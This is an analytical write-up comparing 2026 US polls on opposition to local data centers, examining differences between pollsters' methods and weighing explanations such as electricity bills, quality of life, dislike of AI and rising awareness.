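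POLITICO's polling does allow the comparison, because Public First, a London polling company, asked Americans in both January and July 2026 about a data center within three miles of their home. The opposition figures below come from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), and the support figures come from the trade site BTW Media. Each cell gives support, then opposition, with net support in brackets.

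| 2024 vote | January 2026 | July 2026 | Change in net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 36% to 33% (+3) | 22% to 53% (−31) | −34 |
| Trump | 45% to 26% (+19) | 34% to 33% (+1) | −18 |

Harris voters moved almost twice as far as Trump voters. If Public First interviewed about 800 of each in both rounds, the margin of error on the 16-point difference between the two swings would be about 11 points, so Harris voters probably did move further, though perhaps not by as much as the table shows. The gap in opposition between the two groups grew from 7 points to 20. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, describe attitudes as more sour and more polarized. Their account is compatible with Franklin's, since both groups turned against data centers, though Harris voters did so faster.

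POLITICO's figures run to July, so they include about two months of change after Heatmap's May wave. They show Trump voters evenly divided, although Heatmap had already found 63% of them opposed. A third of Trump voters in POLITICO's poll took neither side, and many of them might have chosen opposition in Heatmap's survey. The levels of opposition in the two polls are therefore not comparable, but POLITICO's January and July results can be compared with each other.

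In January, most of the difference in support between Trump and Harris voters came from Trump voters who called themselves MAGA Republicans. Among them, 55% supported a local data center, compared with 38% of other Trump voters and 36% of Harris voters, according to Viral Trends Report (2026), a blog that reposted POLITICO's article on the January poll. Trump had written on social media the month before that "Data Centers are key" to American dominance in AI, and POLITICO suggested that his enthusiasm might partly explain Republican support.

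That loyalty seems to have weakened by July. The January figures imply that about four in ten Trump voters were MAGA Republicans. If support in the MAGA group had stayed at 55%, support among other Trump voters would have had to halve, to about 19%, to bring overall support among Trump voters down to 34%. More likely, support fell in both groups.

Change Research's polls allow a second comparison by party, on whether to build data centers in the United States at all. Between December and April, support fell from 33% to 23% or 24% among Democrats and from 56% to between 47% and 52% among Republicans, depending on the wording of the April question. Democratic support fell slightly more in percentage points and also more as a share of its December level, by over a quarter compared with at most a sixth for Republicans. For local construction, Change Research published support by party in December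 but opposition by party in April, so those figures cannot be compared directly.

Republican support also fell sharply. Heatmap's February figures for rural and other Republicans imply that the party's net support was between −8 and −20. By the August 2026 wave it was −43, according to Common Dreams, a drop of 23 to 35 points in six months. The turn was therefore not mainly a Democratic one, though POLITICO's poll might suggest it was.

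The change in opposition differed most by education. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* compares its July survey of 1,100 likely voters with one from December 2025. Opposition to a data center in or near the respondent's community rose from 52% to 79% among people with postgraduate degrees and from 47% to 72% among those with college degrees, but only from 28% to 37% among people with a high school education. The rises among graduates are too large for chance to explain. If each survey included about 250 people with a high school education, however, chance alone could produce a change of about 8 points in that group, so its 9-point rise is barely distinguishable from no change.

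Because graduates lean Democratic, Emerson and POLITICO may well have measured much the same movement in different ways. The size of Emerson's education gaps is harder to accept. Emerson found a 24-point gap between postgraduates and people with a high school education in December and a 42-point gap in July, whereas Gallup found no meaningful gap in March. Timing cannot explain the disagreement, because Gallup's survey fell between Emerson's two.

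Differences in how many people were undecided might explain part of it. In the poll that The Common Sense reported, 17% of people without a degree were unsure about new data centers, compared with 8% of graduates. Emerson counted many people as neutral in December, and if most of them had no degree, that would have lowered its measure of opposition in that group. By July, however, only 10% of Emerson's sample was neutral, which is too few to easily explain a 42-point gap. Emerson has good evidence that graduates' opinions shifted a great deal, but another poll needs to confirm its finding that most less educated voters still did not oppose new data centers.

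Voters under 35 were the most opposed group in May, at 80% or 83%, but how far they had moved is unknown. Annenberg gives figures by age only for the summer. Meyer writes that adults younger than 34 stood out for their opposition to data centers and AI in "virtually all" of Heatmap's polls. If that includes the earlier waves, young voters were already more opposed than older voters before the swing, and the gap between them in May overstates how much further young voters had moved.

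## Whether other polls found the same thing

Polls taken between March and July 2026 found that anywhere from 34% to 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area. Heatmap's May survey and Gallup's March survey both found 71% opposed. The lowest figure came from *Behind the Backlash* (2026), a survey by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs. That result is the hardest to reconcile with Heatmap's because Milltown was interviewing voters on some of the same days.

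Most other polls fell in between. The Economist/YouGov (2026) began a survey of adult citizens the day after Heatmap finished. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) covers April, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) early May, and Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* (2026) late June. The July figures for the POLITICO Poll come from BTW Media.

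Questions in the table are paraphrased unless they appear in quotation marks. The last column gives opponents as a percentage of the people who took a side, excluding anyone who was neutral or unsure.

| Poll and dates (2026) | Sample and method | Data center asked about | On neither side | Support to oppose | Opponents among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2–18 | 1,000 adults chosen at random | "in your area to support artificial intelligence" | 2%; no neutral answer | 27% to 71% | 72% |
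| Change Research, April 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters, online | In the local area | About 9% | 25–26% to 65% | 72% |
| Global Strategy Group, April 9–19 | 1,003 registered voters, online panel | In the community | 22% not sure | 35% to 44% | 56% |
| Napolitan News Service, May 5–6 | 1,000 registered voters, online | "in your community", after a list of internet uses | 11% not sure | 49% to 40% | 45% |
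| Milltown Partners, May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters, online panels | Near home | 28% | 38% to 34% | 47% |
| Heatmap, May 15–28 | 4,118 registered voters, text-to-web | "near where you live" | 8% | 21% to 71% | 77% |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens, online panel | "in your community" | 16% not sure | 24% to 60% | 71% |
| University of Virginia, published June 17 | About 3,200 adults | "in your local area to support artificial intelligence" | About 17% "no opinion" | About 17% to 65% | 79% |
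| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online, some by phone | In the area | 25% neither | 14% to 61% | 81% |
| Rasmussen Reports, June 21–23 | 1,129 likely voters, phone and online | "in your community" | 9% | 39% to 52% | 57% |
| Emerson College Polling, July 19–20 | 1,100 likely voters, text-to-web and panel | In or near the community | 10% neutral | 27% to 63% | 70% |
| POLITICO Poll, July | Adults, online | Within three miles of home | 35% | 24% to 41% | 63% |

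The University of Virginia reported only that fewer than one in five people supported a local data center. The 17% in the table is calculated from its count of 2,642 respondents who did not support one.

Much of the difference between these polls comes from how many people took no side. In late winter, Annenberg found 49% opposed and 21% in support, while Gallup, interviewing at about the same time, found 71% opposed. But among people who took a side, opponents made up 70% in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. Leaving out people who took no side makes polls with different answer choices easier to compare, but it assumes that those people would split like everyone else if pressed, which may not be true.

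By that measure, seven of the twelve polls fall between 70% and 81%, so Heatmap's 77% is not unusual. The other five range from 45% to 63%. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported another June poll in which opponents outnumbered supporters. People in that poll tended not to favor a local data center, regardless of how much they felt they knew about the subject.

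### Why Gallup already had 71% in March

Gallup found 71% opposed to new data centers only a few weeks after Heatmap's February wave found 52%. The main reason for the gap is probably that Gallup listed four answers, two in favor and two against. About 2% of its respondents gave no opinion, while 20% of Heatmap's took neither side. Among people who took a side, 72% were opposed in Gallup's survey and 65% in Heatmap's, which reduces the gap from 19 points to 7.

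Gallup's 72% in March was 7 points higher than Heatmap's 65% in February, but the few weeks between the polls could account for the difference. Heatmap's figure on the same measure rose to 77% in May, so Gallup's fits between Heatmap's two results.

Gallup's other questions may also have affected the result. They covered the quality of the environment, the supply of energy and nuclear power plants, so some people may have been thinking about pollution when they answered. The four-answer format does not always produce opposition as high as 71%, though. Gallup modeled the data center question on one it has asked about nuclear plants since 2001, and only 53% of the same respondents opposed a nuclear plant in their area. The highest opposition Gallup has recorded for nuclear plants is 63%. Bonifield (2026), a writer at The Verge, reported that Gallup had selected its 1,000 adults at random, so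 the result does not depend on who volunteers for online surveys.

Gallup first asked about data centers in March, so it has no earlier figure to compare with 71%. Comparing it with another pollster's earlier figure would not measure the change in opinion, because the result would also include differences between the two pollsters' samples, questions and answer choices. Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers* reports that the polling company Ipsos found 47% opposed and 38% in support in November 2025, when it surveyed 4,000 US residents for the real estate company Redfin. Gallup's figure four months later is 24 points higher than that 47%, but Annenberg's 49%, from about the same time as Gallup's survey, is only 2 points higher.

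The University of Virginia made a looser comparison of this kind, writing that nationwide polls six months earlier had found a little less than half the public willing to support a local data center, and that the number was now closer to 20%. Support fell, but not necessarily by that much. The POLITICO Poll, which asked the same question both times, found a drop from 37% in January to 24% in July.

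### Mentioning AI in the question

Gallup and the University of Virginia both told respondents in the question that the data center would support artificial intelligence. A critic could object that they were really measuring dislike of AI. Change Research tested this in April with two versions of its question. One described data centers as powering technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)", and the other described them as facilities that "store information and process data".

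When the question mentioned AI, 35% supported building data centers across the United States and 55% opposed it, compared with 37% and 51% when it didn't. If half the sample saw each version, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points in opposition, so even the national effect is uncertain. For a data center in the local area, opposition was 65% with either wording, and support differed by at most a point. The results for property near home were almost as close.

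Change Research tried both versions in the same survey, so its result is better evidence about wording than any comparison between pollsters. Mentioning AI probably didn't add much to the opposition that Gallup and Heatmap measured. By April, however, many people may already have connected data centers with AI, in which case they learned nothing new from the mention. The same test a year earlier might have come out differently.

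Other wording changes may matter more. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that half of adults in POLITICO's January poll supported a plan to build more data centers in the country. POLITICO also asked about a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centers. Support among Harris voters was 49% for the general plan and 28% for Trump's, and among undecided midterm voters it was 36% and 15%. The second question added both Trump and AI, so we can't tell from it which one lowered support. Change Research's test suggests it was mostly Trump. None of the questions in the table named the president.

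Napolitan's May poll, for which RMG Research did the interviewing, gave the most promotional description of a data center. It described one as housing computers for high-speed internet, used for remote work, education, telehealth, streaming, social media and smartphones. It found 49% in favor of one in their community and 40% opposed. On the next question, voters split 41% to 42% between a candidate who would ban new data centers because of their energy and water use and one who would build them for the jobs and tax revenue.

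The friendly description probably helped, but Napolitan did not test a version without it. The even split on the candidates could mean that mentioning energy and water canceled some of the description's effect, or that people who oppose a local data center hesitate to ban all new ones.

The question in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) began with the statement that the computer industry "is building massive data centers needed to meet the demand" from AI. It can be hard to guess which way such wording leans, since "massive" might alarm people and "needed" might reassure them. Rasmussen found 39% in support, nearly the same as Milltown, but far fewer people were on neither side.

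### Heatmap and Milltown in May

Axios reported that 38% of Milltown's respondents would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, for net support of +4. Heatmap found net support of −50. Both companies surveyed registered voters, and their interviewing overlapped from May 15 to May 20, so differences in dates or population can hardly explain the 54-point gap. Chance can't explain it either, since the margin of error for Milltown's survey was 3 points.

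Milltown interviewed extra voters in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, all states with current data center projects. This may have raised the support it found. In POLITICO's January poll, 53% of people living within a mile of a data center would have supported another nearby, compared with 31% of those living 20 miles or more away. Pollsters normally weight such extra interviews down to match the states' share of the electorate. Milltown's stated margin of error is wide for a sample of 6,872 people, which suggests it made a large allowance for weighting.

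But the extra interviews cannot explain the gap between Milltown's 34% and Heatmap's 71%. Even if Milltown left them unweighted, and 70% of its respondents lived in those five states, which have about 30% of the US population, opposition would have to be about 6% in the five states and 99% in the rest of the country for both polls to be right. Heatmap found at least 69% opposed in every region.

A neutral answer option can explain more of the difference between the polls. In Milltown's survey, 28% of voters took neither side, compared with 8% in Heatmap's. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) describes Milltown's voters as evenly divided among supporters, opponents and the undecided. Milltown let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a moratorium, and it probably offered the same choice when asking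 about a data center near home.

The share of respondents on neither side was 20 points higher in Milltown's survey than in Heatmap's. If all of those extra respondents would have been opponents in a survey like Heatmap's, Milltown would have found 54% opposed instead of 34%. Even if a neutral answer had this maximum effect, 34 points of the gap in net support would remain. More importantly, a neutral answer cannot explain why 38% of Milltown's respondents supported a data center near home when only 21% of Heatmap's did, because adding one draws people away from support as well as from opposition.

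#### Online panels

Milltown recruited respondents from online panels, whose members usually answer surveys for small rewards, while Embold texts people from the voter file. Several panel polls have found less opposition than polls that recruit by text. In April, Global Strategy Group's panel survey found 44% opposed to a data center in their community, days after Change Research found 65% opposed to local construction.

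However, YouGov also uses an online panel, and it found 60% opposed and 24% in support less than two weeks after Milltown finished. YouGov's respondents had just answered seven questions about AI. One asked whether they agreed that everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, which may have made some of them more pessimistic. That is unlikely to account for the whole 26-point gap in opposition between the two polls, so Milltown's use of panels doesn't by itself explain why it found less opposition.

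A common worry about paid panels is that some members click through questionnaires carelessly to collect the reward. Random answers would bring support and opposition closer together. But even if half of the random answers were "support", nearly 60% of the sample would have had to answer at random to raise support from 21% to 38%.

Milltown's panels also probably weren't full of people who like data centers, since 49% of respondents in the same survey supported a moratorium on building new ones and only 16% opposed it. Heatmap, citing its own polls, calls support for a moratorium "the overwhelming political opinion", so the two surveys lean the same way on this. At least 22% of Milltown's respondents must have supported a data center near home without opposing a moratorium. Some of them may want construction to wait for better rules. Others may tend to support any proposal in a questionnaire,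 which would raise support for both the data center and the moratorium.

#### What remains of the disagreement

Wording could account for much of the remaining difference between Milltown's and Heatmap's results. Napolitan's poll, taken a few days before Milltown's began, also surveyed registered voters online and found more support than opposition, after giving a flattering description of data centers. If Milltown described them similarly, or asked about jobs and growth first, support would probably have been higher than in Heatmap's survey. Press accounts only paraphrase Milltown's question, so they don't show whether it did either.

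The two companies also have opposite commercial interests. Milltown advises AI companies on communications and advertises its report as containing "the messages most likely to move public opinion". Its business benefits if the public can be persuaded, while Heatmap Pro's benefits if the public is angry. These interests don't show that either company's numbers are wrong.

We can therefore set aside chance, the five oversampled states, and differences in date and population as explanations, and a neutral answer could account for at most 20 of the 54 points. The available polls cannot separate the effect of Milltown's panels from that of its wording. To do that, a pollster would have to ask a panel and people recruited from the voter file the same question at the same time.

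Heatmap's result is still a better guide than Milltown's to the balance of opinion in May. Gallup chose people at random, and Annenberg's sample was nationally representative. Among those who took a side, opponents made up 72% in Gallup's survey and 81% in Annenberg's, close to Heatmap's 77% and far from Milltown's 47%.

### Polls that repeated the same question

The table compares Heatmap's series with four others in which a pollster asked the same question more than once. The last column shows the change in net support divided by the approximate number of months between surveys.

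| Series | Support | Oppose | Change in net support | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, August 2025 to May 2026 | 43% to 21% | 42% to 71% | −51 | −5.7 |
| Change Research, December 2025 to April 2026 | 36% to 25–26% | 52% to 65% | About −24 | −6.0 |
| Emerson College Polling, December 2025 to July 2026 | 33% to 27% | 42% to 63% | −27 | −3.9 |
| POLITICO Poll, January to July 2026 | 37% to 24% | 28% to 41% | −26 | −4.3 |
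| Annenberg, February–March to June–July 2026 | 21% to 14% | 49% to 61% | −19 | −4.8 |

Opinion moved against local data centers in every series, by far more than chance would usually produce. Annenberg's results also make it unlikely that the shift came only from pollsters reaching more hostile people. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI did not change. If the second sample had contained more people who disliked technology in general, both shares should have risen.

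New opponents seem to have come mostly from neutral respondents in Emerson's polls and from former supporters in POLITICO's, though neither pollster followed the same people over time. In Emerson's polls, support fell by 6 points, opposition rose by 21, and the neutral share dropped from 25% to 10%. In POLITICO's, support fell by 13 points and opposition rose by 13, while about a third of respondents remained on neither side.

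Opposition continued to rise in POLITICO's polls into the autumn. *July 2026 POLITICO Poll results on data centers, taxes and candidate scandals* (Wiederkehr, 2026) reported that by July a plurality of Americans opposed a data center near where they live. In October, POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reported that 50% opposed one within three miles, the highest figure since the series began. Opposition in YouGov's polls also edged up, from 60% at the start of June to almost two-thirds at the end of August (*Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, 2026), though a rise that small could be chance.

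### The size of the swing

These series confirm the direction of Heatmap's swing but give weaker support for its full size. Change Research recorded an equally rapid decline, but it is Embold's parent company, so its result is not an independent check. The three independent series moved by 3.9 to 4.8 points a month. At that rate, net support would have fallen by about 35 to 43 points in nine months, less than the 51 points Heatmap found.

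Between January and October, opposition in the POLITICO Poll rose 22 points, from 28% to 50%. In Heatmap's survey, it rose 29 points over a different nine-month period.

Part of this difference comes from the answer choices. When a third of respondents take neither side, as in POLITICO's poll, fewer people can move the net figure. Among people who took a side, opposition grew slightly faster in POLITICO's poll than in Heatmap's. It rose from 43% to 63% in POLITICO's poll between January and July, about 3.3 points a month, and from 49% to 77% in Heatmap's, about 3.1 points a month. Annenberg's rise, from 70% to 81%, was a little slower, and Emerson's, from 56% to 70%, was slower still.

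Heatmap's first survey could also have exaggerated the swing if it was unusually favorable to data centers, but it does not seem to have been. Net support was +1 in that survey, in August 2025, compared with −9 in an Ipsos poll in November, −9 in an Emerson poll in December and +9 in a POLITICO poll in January. Those results vary too much to show a trend, but they make a nearly even split in August quite believable.

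The final wave is more likely to have overstated the swing. Heatmap's −50 in May was the lowest net support in any of these polls, though the University of Virginia's −48 and Annenberg's −47 were close. The steepest part of Heatmap's decline also has the least corroboration from other polls. Heatmap found a 26-point fall between February and May, while Annenberg found a 19-point fall over a somewhat longer period that included most of the same spring. Independent polls support a nine-month swing of at least 35 points, and the evidence for the remaining 15 or so comes mainly from Embold and its parent company.

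## Why opinion changed

Pollsters and journalists have offered four main explanations for the turn against data centers: rising electricity bills; worry about water, noise and local character; dislike of AI; and growing attention from news outlets and politicians. More than one could be right, and a voter may have had several reasons.

A reason for opposing a data center does not by itself explain why opposition grew. Data centers were already noisy in August 2025, so noise can explain the swing only if more people have since heard about it or begun to mind it more.

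### Electricity bills

The share of voters in Heatmap's polls who blamed new data centers for rising electricity prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026, Meyer reported. That 25-point rise nearly matches the 29-point rise in local opposition over the same months. Greenfield, Embold's chief executive, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs" and that people were tying data centers to those costs "rightly or wrongly".

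The polling company Morning Consult found a similar trend. In May, 69% of voters blamed AI data centers for rising household electricity prices, according to Tampa Free Press' *Lights Out?*, up 15 points since October 2025, when data centers were the least-blamed factor on the list. Fewer voters wanted to limit construction, with 42% supporting a ban on data centers near residential areas. When voters had to choose, 45% preferred to keep building and expand the energy supply, while 39% preferred to halt construction.

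Voters were right that electricity was getting more expensive. Average rates went up 7.1% in 2025, according to Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* (2026). Jennifer Bosco of the National Consumer Law Center told Fortune (2025) that the cost of utility service had become "the new 'cost of eggs' concern" for many consumers.

But more people blamed their power company than blamed data centers. In March 2026, Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* reported that three-quarters of adults said their home energy costs had risen in the last few years. Of those, 64% said a major reason was that utility companies wanted to make more money, and 43% said the same of data centers using more energy. This is compatible with the electricity explanation, because a person can blame both, and a town can refuse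 to approve a data center even though it usually can't get rid of its power company.

Pew's results by party and region fit the explanation less well. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to call data centers a major reason for higher bills, so blaming them for bills does not explain why Democrats were more opposed to having one nearby. In the Northeast, 56% said their energy costs had gone up a lot, compared with 43% in the Midwest and 40% in the South. If bills were the main cause, opposition should have been highest in the Northeast. But a Gallup poll from the same month found opposition slightly lower in the East than in the Midwest or the South, although its regional samples were small.

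#### The real effect on bills

Most studies of past prices have found that data centers did little to raise household bills, and some found that data centers lowered bills slightly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in October 2025 that rates tended to rise less where demand for electricity grew, according to Latitude Media. The laboratory gave more weight to the costs of replacing old poles and wires and dealing with extreme weather.

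*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that from 2015 to 2024, each 10% increase in data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. Its statistical method is meant to correct for the possibility that companies choose sites where power will stay cheap. EPRI (2026), a research institute funded largely by power companies, explains that a large new customer can lower rates by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, produced two estimates of the effect on monthly household bills, an increase of about 35 cents and a decrease of $2. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

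The consulting firm E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that Berkeley Lab's pattern did not hold in the region served by PJM, the grid operator for mostly eastern states including Virginia, where data centers are most concentrated. Senator Elizabeth Warren claimed that bills near large data centers had gone up by as much as 267%. *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026) rated the claim mostly false because the figure was for wholesale prices. But it also found that power companies had passed higher costs on to customers, especially in areas with many data centers.

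Future effects could be larger. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled 371 announced projects in Texas. In one representative case, supplying them by 2030 added 1.64 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents.

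Voters' beliefs about bills therefore changed much faster than the evidence did. Those beliefs could still have driven the swing, since people act on what they think is raising their bills. Most people must have picked them up from news coverage, politicians or other people, because a bill shows a higher price but not its cause.

### Water, noise and the character of a place

In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents of local data centers to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, in which Gallup included noise. About one in five mentioned quality-of-life concerns, such as traffic, a growing population or a better use for the land. A similar share gave economic reasons, and Pluribus News reported that 15% mentioned higher utility bills.

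At most a third of opponents in Gallup's survey were worried about energy costs, even counting everyone who mentioned energy use. That doesn't fit well with Greenfield's view that opposition is mostly about energy costs. Bills may have become more important to opponents in the month between Gallup's survey and Heatmap's May wave, but probably not by enough to account for most of the opposition.

Polls that offer a list of reasons give a different ranking. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* reported that in mid-May 58.8% of adults said they would think about higher energy or water prices when considering a local data center, and 50.4% about harm to the environment. Many people who would not bring up prices themselves may select them from a list. Lists can also make every concern look equally important. In a July poll by Morning Consult, reported in ARI's *Data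 Center National Polling* (2026), 77% were concerned about higher electricity bills, 77% about taxpayers subsidizing construction without knowing the full cost, and 75% about agreements negotiated without enough public input. ARI, an advocacy group that favors regulating AI, worded the subsidy item to say that taxpayers "are forced into" paying them, and few people would say they were unconcerned about that.

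#### The Harvard survey

Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, tried to measure how much different concerns matter without asking people to rank them. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes the survey, for which YouGov interviewed 1,000 Americans in November 2025. Respondents predicted how a large facility in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, long-term jobs, economic growth and quality of life, and said whether they would support a data center nearby.

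People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. Only 8% of respondents, or about 80 people, expected lower prices, so that comparison is rough. Ansolabehere then took the other four predictions into account, in effect comparing people who expected different prices but agreed about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. This roughly halved the link between expected prices and support. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. An earlier article, Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), said it was twice as important as electricity prices.

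Both versions put quality of life well ahead, but the phrase is so broad that the result is less informative than it sounds. Someone who dislikes data centers for any reason, including their electricity use, will probably predict that one nearby would make life worse. That prediction is partly a restatement of their opposition, so the two naturally go together. Higher bills can also make life in a town worse, and if they do, controlling for quality of life removes part of the real effect of prices.

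The survey also came too early to explain most of the swing. In November, 40% supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed it, according to Axios. Ansolabehere's analysis shows which beliefs separated supporters from opponents at that point, but not which beliefs changed over the following six months.

#### What changed in 2026

Pew's surveys are more useful here because Pew asked the same questions in January and again between July 20 and August 9. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of adults who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%. The share who thought them mostly bad for home energy costs rose less, from 38% to 50%. *Americans’ views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the share of Republicans who thought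 them mostly bad for quality of life also rose, from 24% to 42%. In rural areas, the share who thought them bad for the environment rose from 32% to 50%.

Younger adults and Democrats, who were more opposed to local data centers than older adults and Republicans, were also more concerned about the effect on the environment. In January, Pew Research Center found that 54% of adults under 30 considered data centers mostly bad for the environment, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over. Half of Democrats thought so, compared with 31% of Republicans.

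Dislike of large buildings cannot be the whole explanation. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports an August poll of 2,007 adults by Public First, in which net support was −20 for a local data center and +21 for a warehouse. Warehouses are also big and plain, and they usually bring more trucks. Even a power plant had net support of +2. When Public First asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% wanted to leave it undeveloped and 33% wanted a data center there. The difference must come from something people associate with data centers but not with warehouses, which could be water and electricity use, or AI.

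### Dislike of AI

Gizmodo's report on the Heatmap survey stressed hostility to AI itself. In the May wave, Meyer wrote, 45% of respondents were pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives and 55% about its effect on society. Men over 65 were the only group optimistic about AI's effect on their lives. These figures show that pessimism was common in May, but without an earlier reading they can't show that it had grown.

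Public First found more direct evidence by asking whether the United States should build more of certain facilities. Net support was +18 for data centers that handle online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but −2 for data centers that train AI models. Respondents also gave an office for a new American AI laboratory a net rating of only +5, according to ITIF. An office uses little water and makes little noise, so physical effects can't explain why it was less popular than a data center for banking.

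A month later, another poll found no such difference. Searchlight Institute's *When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs* (2026) reports a net rating of −37 for building data centers to power AI and −39 for online services such as cloud storage. Respondents may have felt warmer toward banking and streaming, which they use every day, than toward "cloud storage". Change Research had also found in April that mentioning AI made no difference to local opposition. Dislike of AI probably adds to opposition when a question makes people compare uses, but many people now object to data centers whatever they are used for.

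#### Annenberg's contrast

The strongest evidence against the AI explanation comes from surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Between late winter and early summer, local opposition to data centers rose 12 points, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

The share who expected a negative effect fell by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points if the two samples were about the same size. The true change was therefore probably between a fall of 8 points and a rise of 2. The Annenberg data can rule out the simplest version of the AI explanation, in which many more people became pessimistic about AI that spring and turned against data centers as a result.

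Annenberg's result doesn't rule out that people who already disliked AI began to oppose data centers for that reason. Suppose the same 40% of the public expects AI to do harm in both March and July. If half of them oppose a local data center in March and 80% do in July, that adds 12 points to total opposition. This could happen if people learned between those months that AI runs in data centers. Mandela Barnes, a Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, described data centers to voters as "some sort of physical manifestation of everything we have ever been worried about".

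Annenberg's comparison of AI users and nonusers also leaves open how much views of AI affect opposition to data centers. Nonusers were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect harm from AI, but only 4 points more likely to oppose a local data center. Even if expecting harm made a person 30 points more likely to oppose a data center, the 25-point difference would produce a gap in opposition of only 7 or 8 points. With about 280 nonusers and 450 heavy users in the sample, chance could easily shrink such a gap to 4 points.

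Opinion of AI could also have worsened before Annenberg's first survey, which began about six months after Heatmap's first wave. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of March that a growing number of Americans saw AI doing more harm than good in their daily lives. Bentley University and Gallup found that Americans' attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest shift among young adults. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026) reported that AI's favorability in Navigator's polls dropped dramatically between December and September, while opposition to local data centers jumped.

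These results make it likely that dislike of AI contributed to the early part of the swing. The effect could also have run in the other direction, since people angry about a data center planned nearby may well think less of AI afterward.

### Familiarity and political attention

Many people first heard of data centers while the swing was under way. Pogorelec reported that in Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of adults who had heard nothing about them fell from 25% in January 2026 to 12% in August, and the share who had heard a lot rose 10 points to 35%.

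In Pew's January survey, people who had heard more about data centers were also more negative about them. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The industry usually responds to bad polls by trying to inform the public better, and Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, told Pluribus News that recent polling showed the need to "educate and inform". Pew's figures suggest that more information may not help, at least if it resembles what people have heard so far.

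Pew's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much awareness alone could have changed opinion. The estimate keeps the views at each level of awareness as they were in January and changes only the sizes of the groups. By August, 35% of adults had heard a lot and about 53% had heard a little. The expected share with a negative view of the effect on home energy costs is then 0.35 × 67% + 0.53 × 42%, or about 46%. The table gives the same calculation for all five effects Pew asked about.

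| Share of adults who think data centers are mostly bad for | January 2026 | Expected in August from awareness alone | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 47% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 46% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 36% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 18% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 15% | 21% |

On this estimate, growing awareness accounts for about two-thirds of the increase on energy costs, half on the environment and a third on quality of life. The true shares may be smaller, because people who already disliked data centers may have followed the news about them more closely. In that case, people who heard about data centers later would not necessarily have become as negative. Either way, awareness leaves much of the change unexplained, especially on quality of life. Opinion must also have become more negative among people who had heard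 the same amount, perhaps because the news itself had become worse.

#### Opposition without a data center nearby

Few opponents were reacting to a data center they knew of. In Milltown's May survey, only 8% of people who opposed data centers said they knew of one near their home, Axios reported. According to Fortune, 8% of all Americans know for sure that they have one nearby. The figures come from different surveys, but they suggest that opponents are no more likely than anyone else to know of a data center in their neighborhood.

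Milltown's 8% figure shows that most opponents did not form their view by living beside a data center they knew about. It doesn't show whether what they heard elsewhere was about AI, water or bills, so it does not establish Axios's interpretation that data centers had become a stand-in for broader anger about AI. Someone who lives 50 miles from the nearest data center can worry that it will raise prices across the shared power grid, or can read about a dry well in another state and fear the same at home. The figure also leaves out people who had heard of a data center planned for their area but not yet built.

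Much of what people heard came from critics. Franklin, the Marquette pollster, told Pluribus News that data centers in Wisconsin had very active opponents and no visible supporters. Franklin said political scientists have found that one-sided information moves opinion much more than a two-sided argument does. Franklin also called the backlash the fastest development in 15 years of Marquette's Wisconsin polling.

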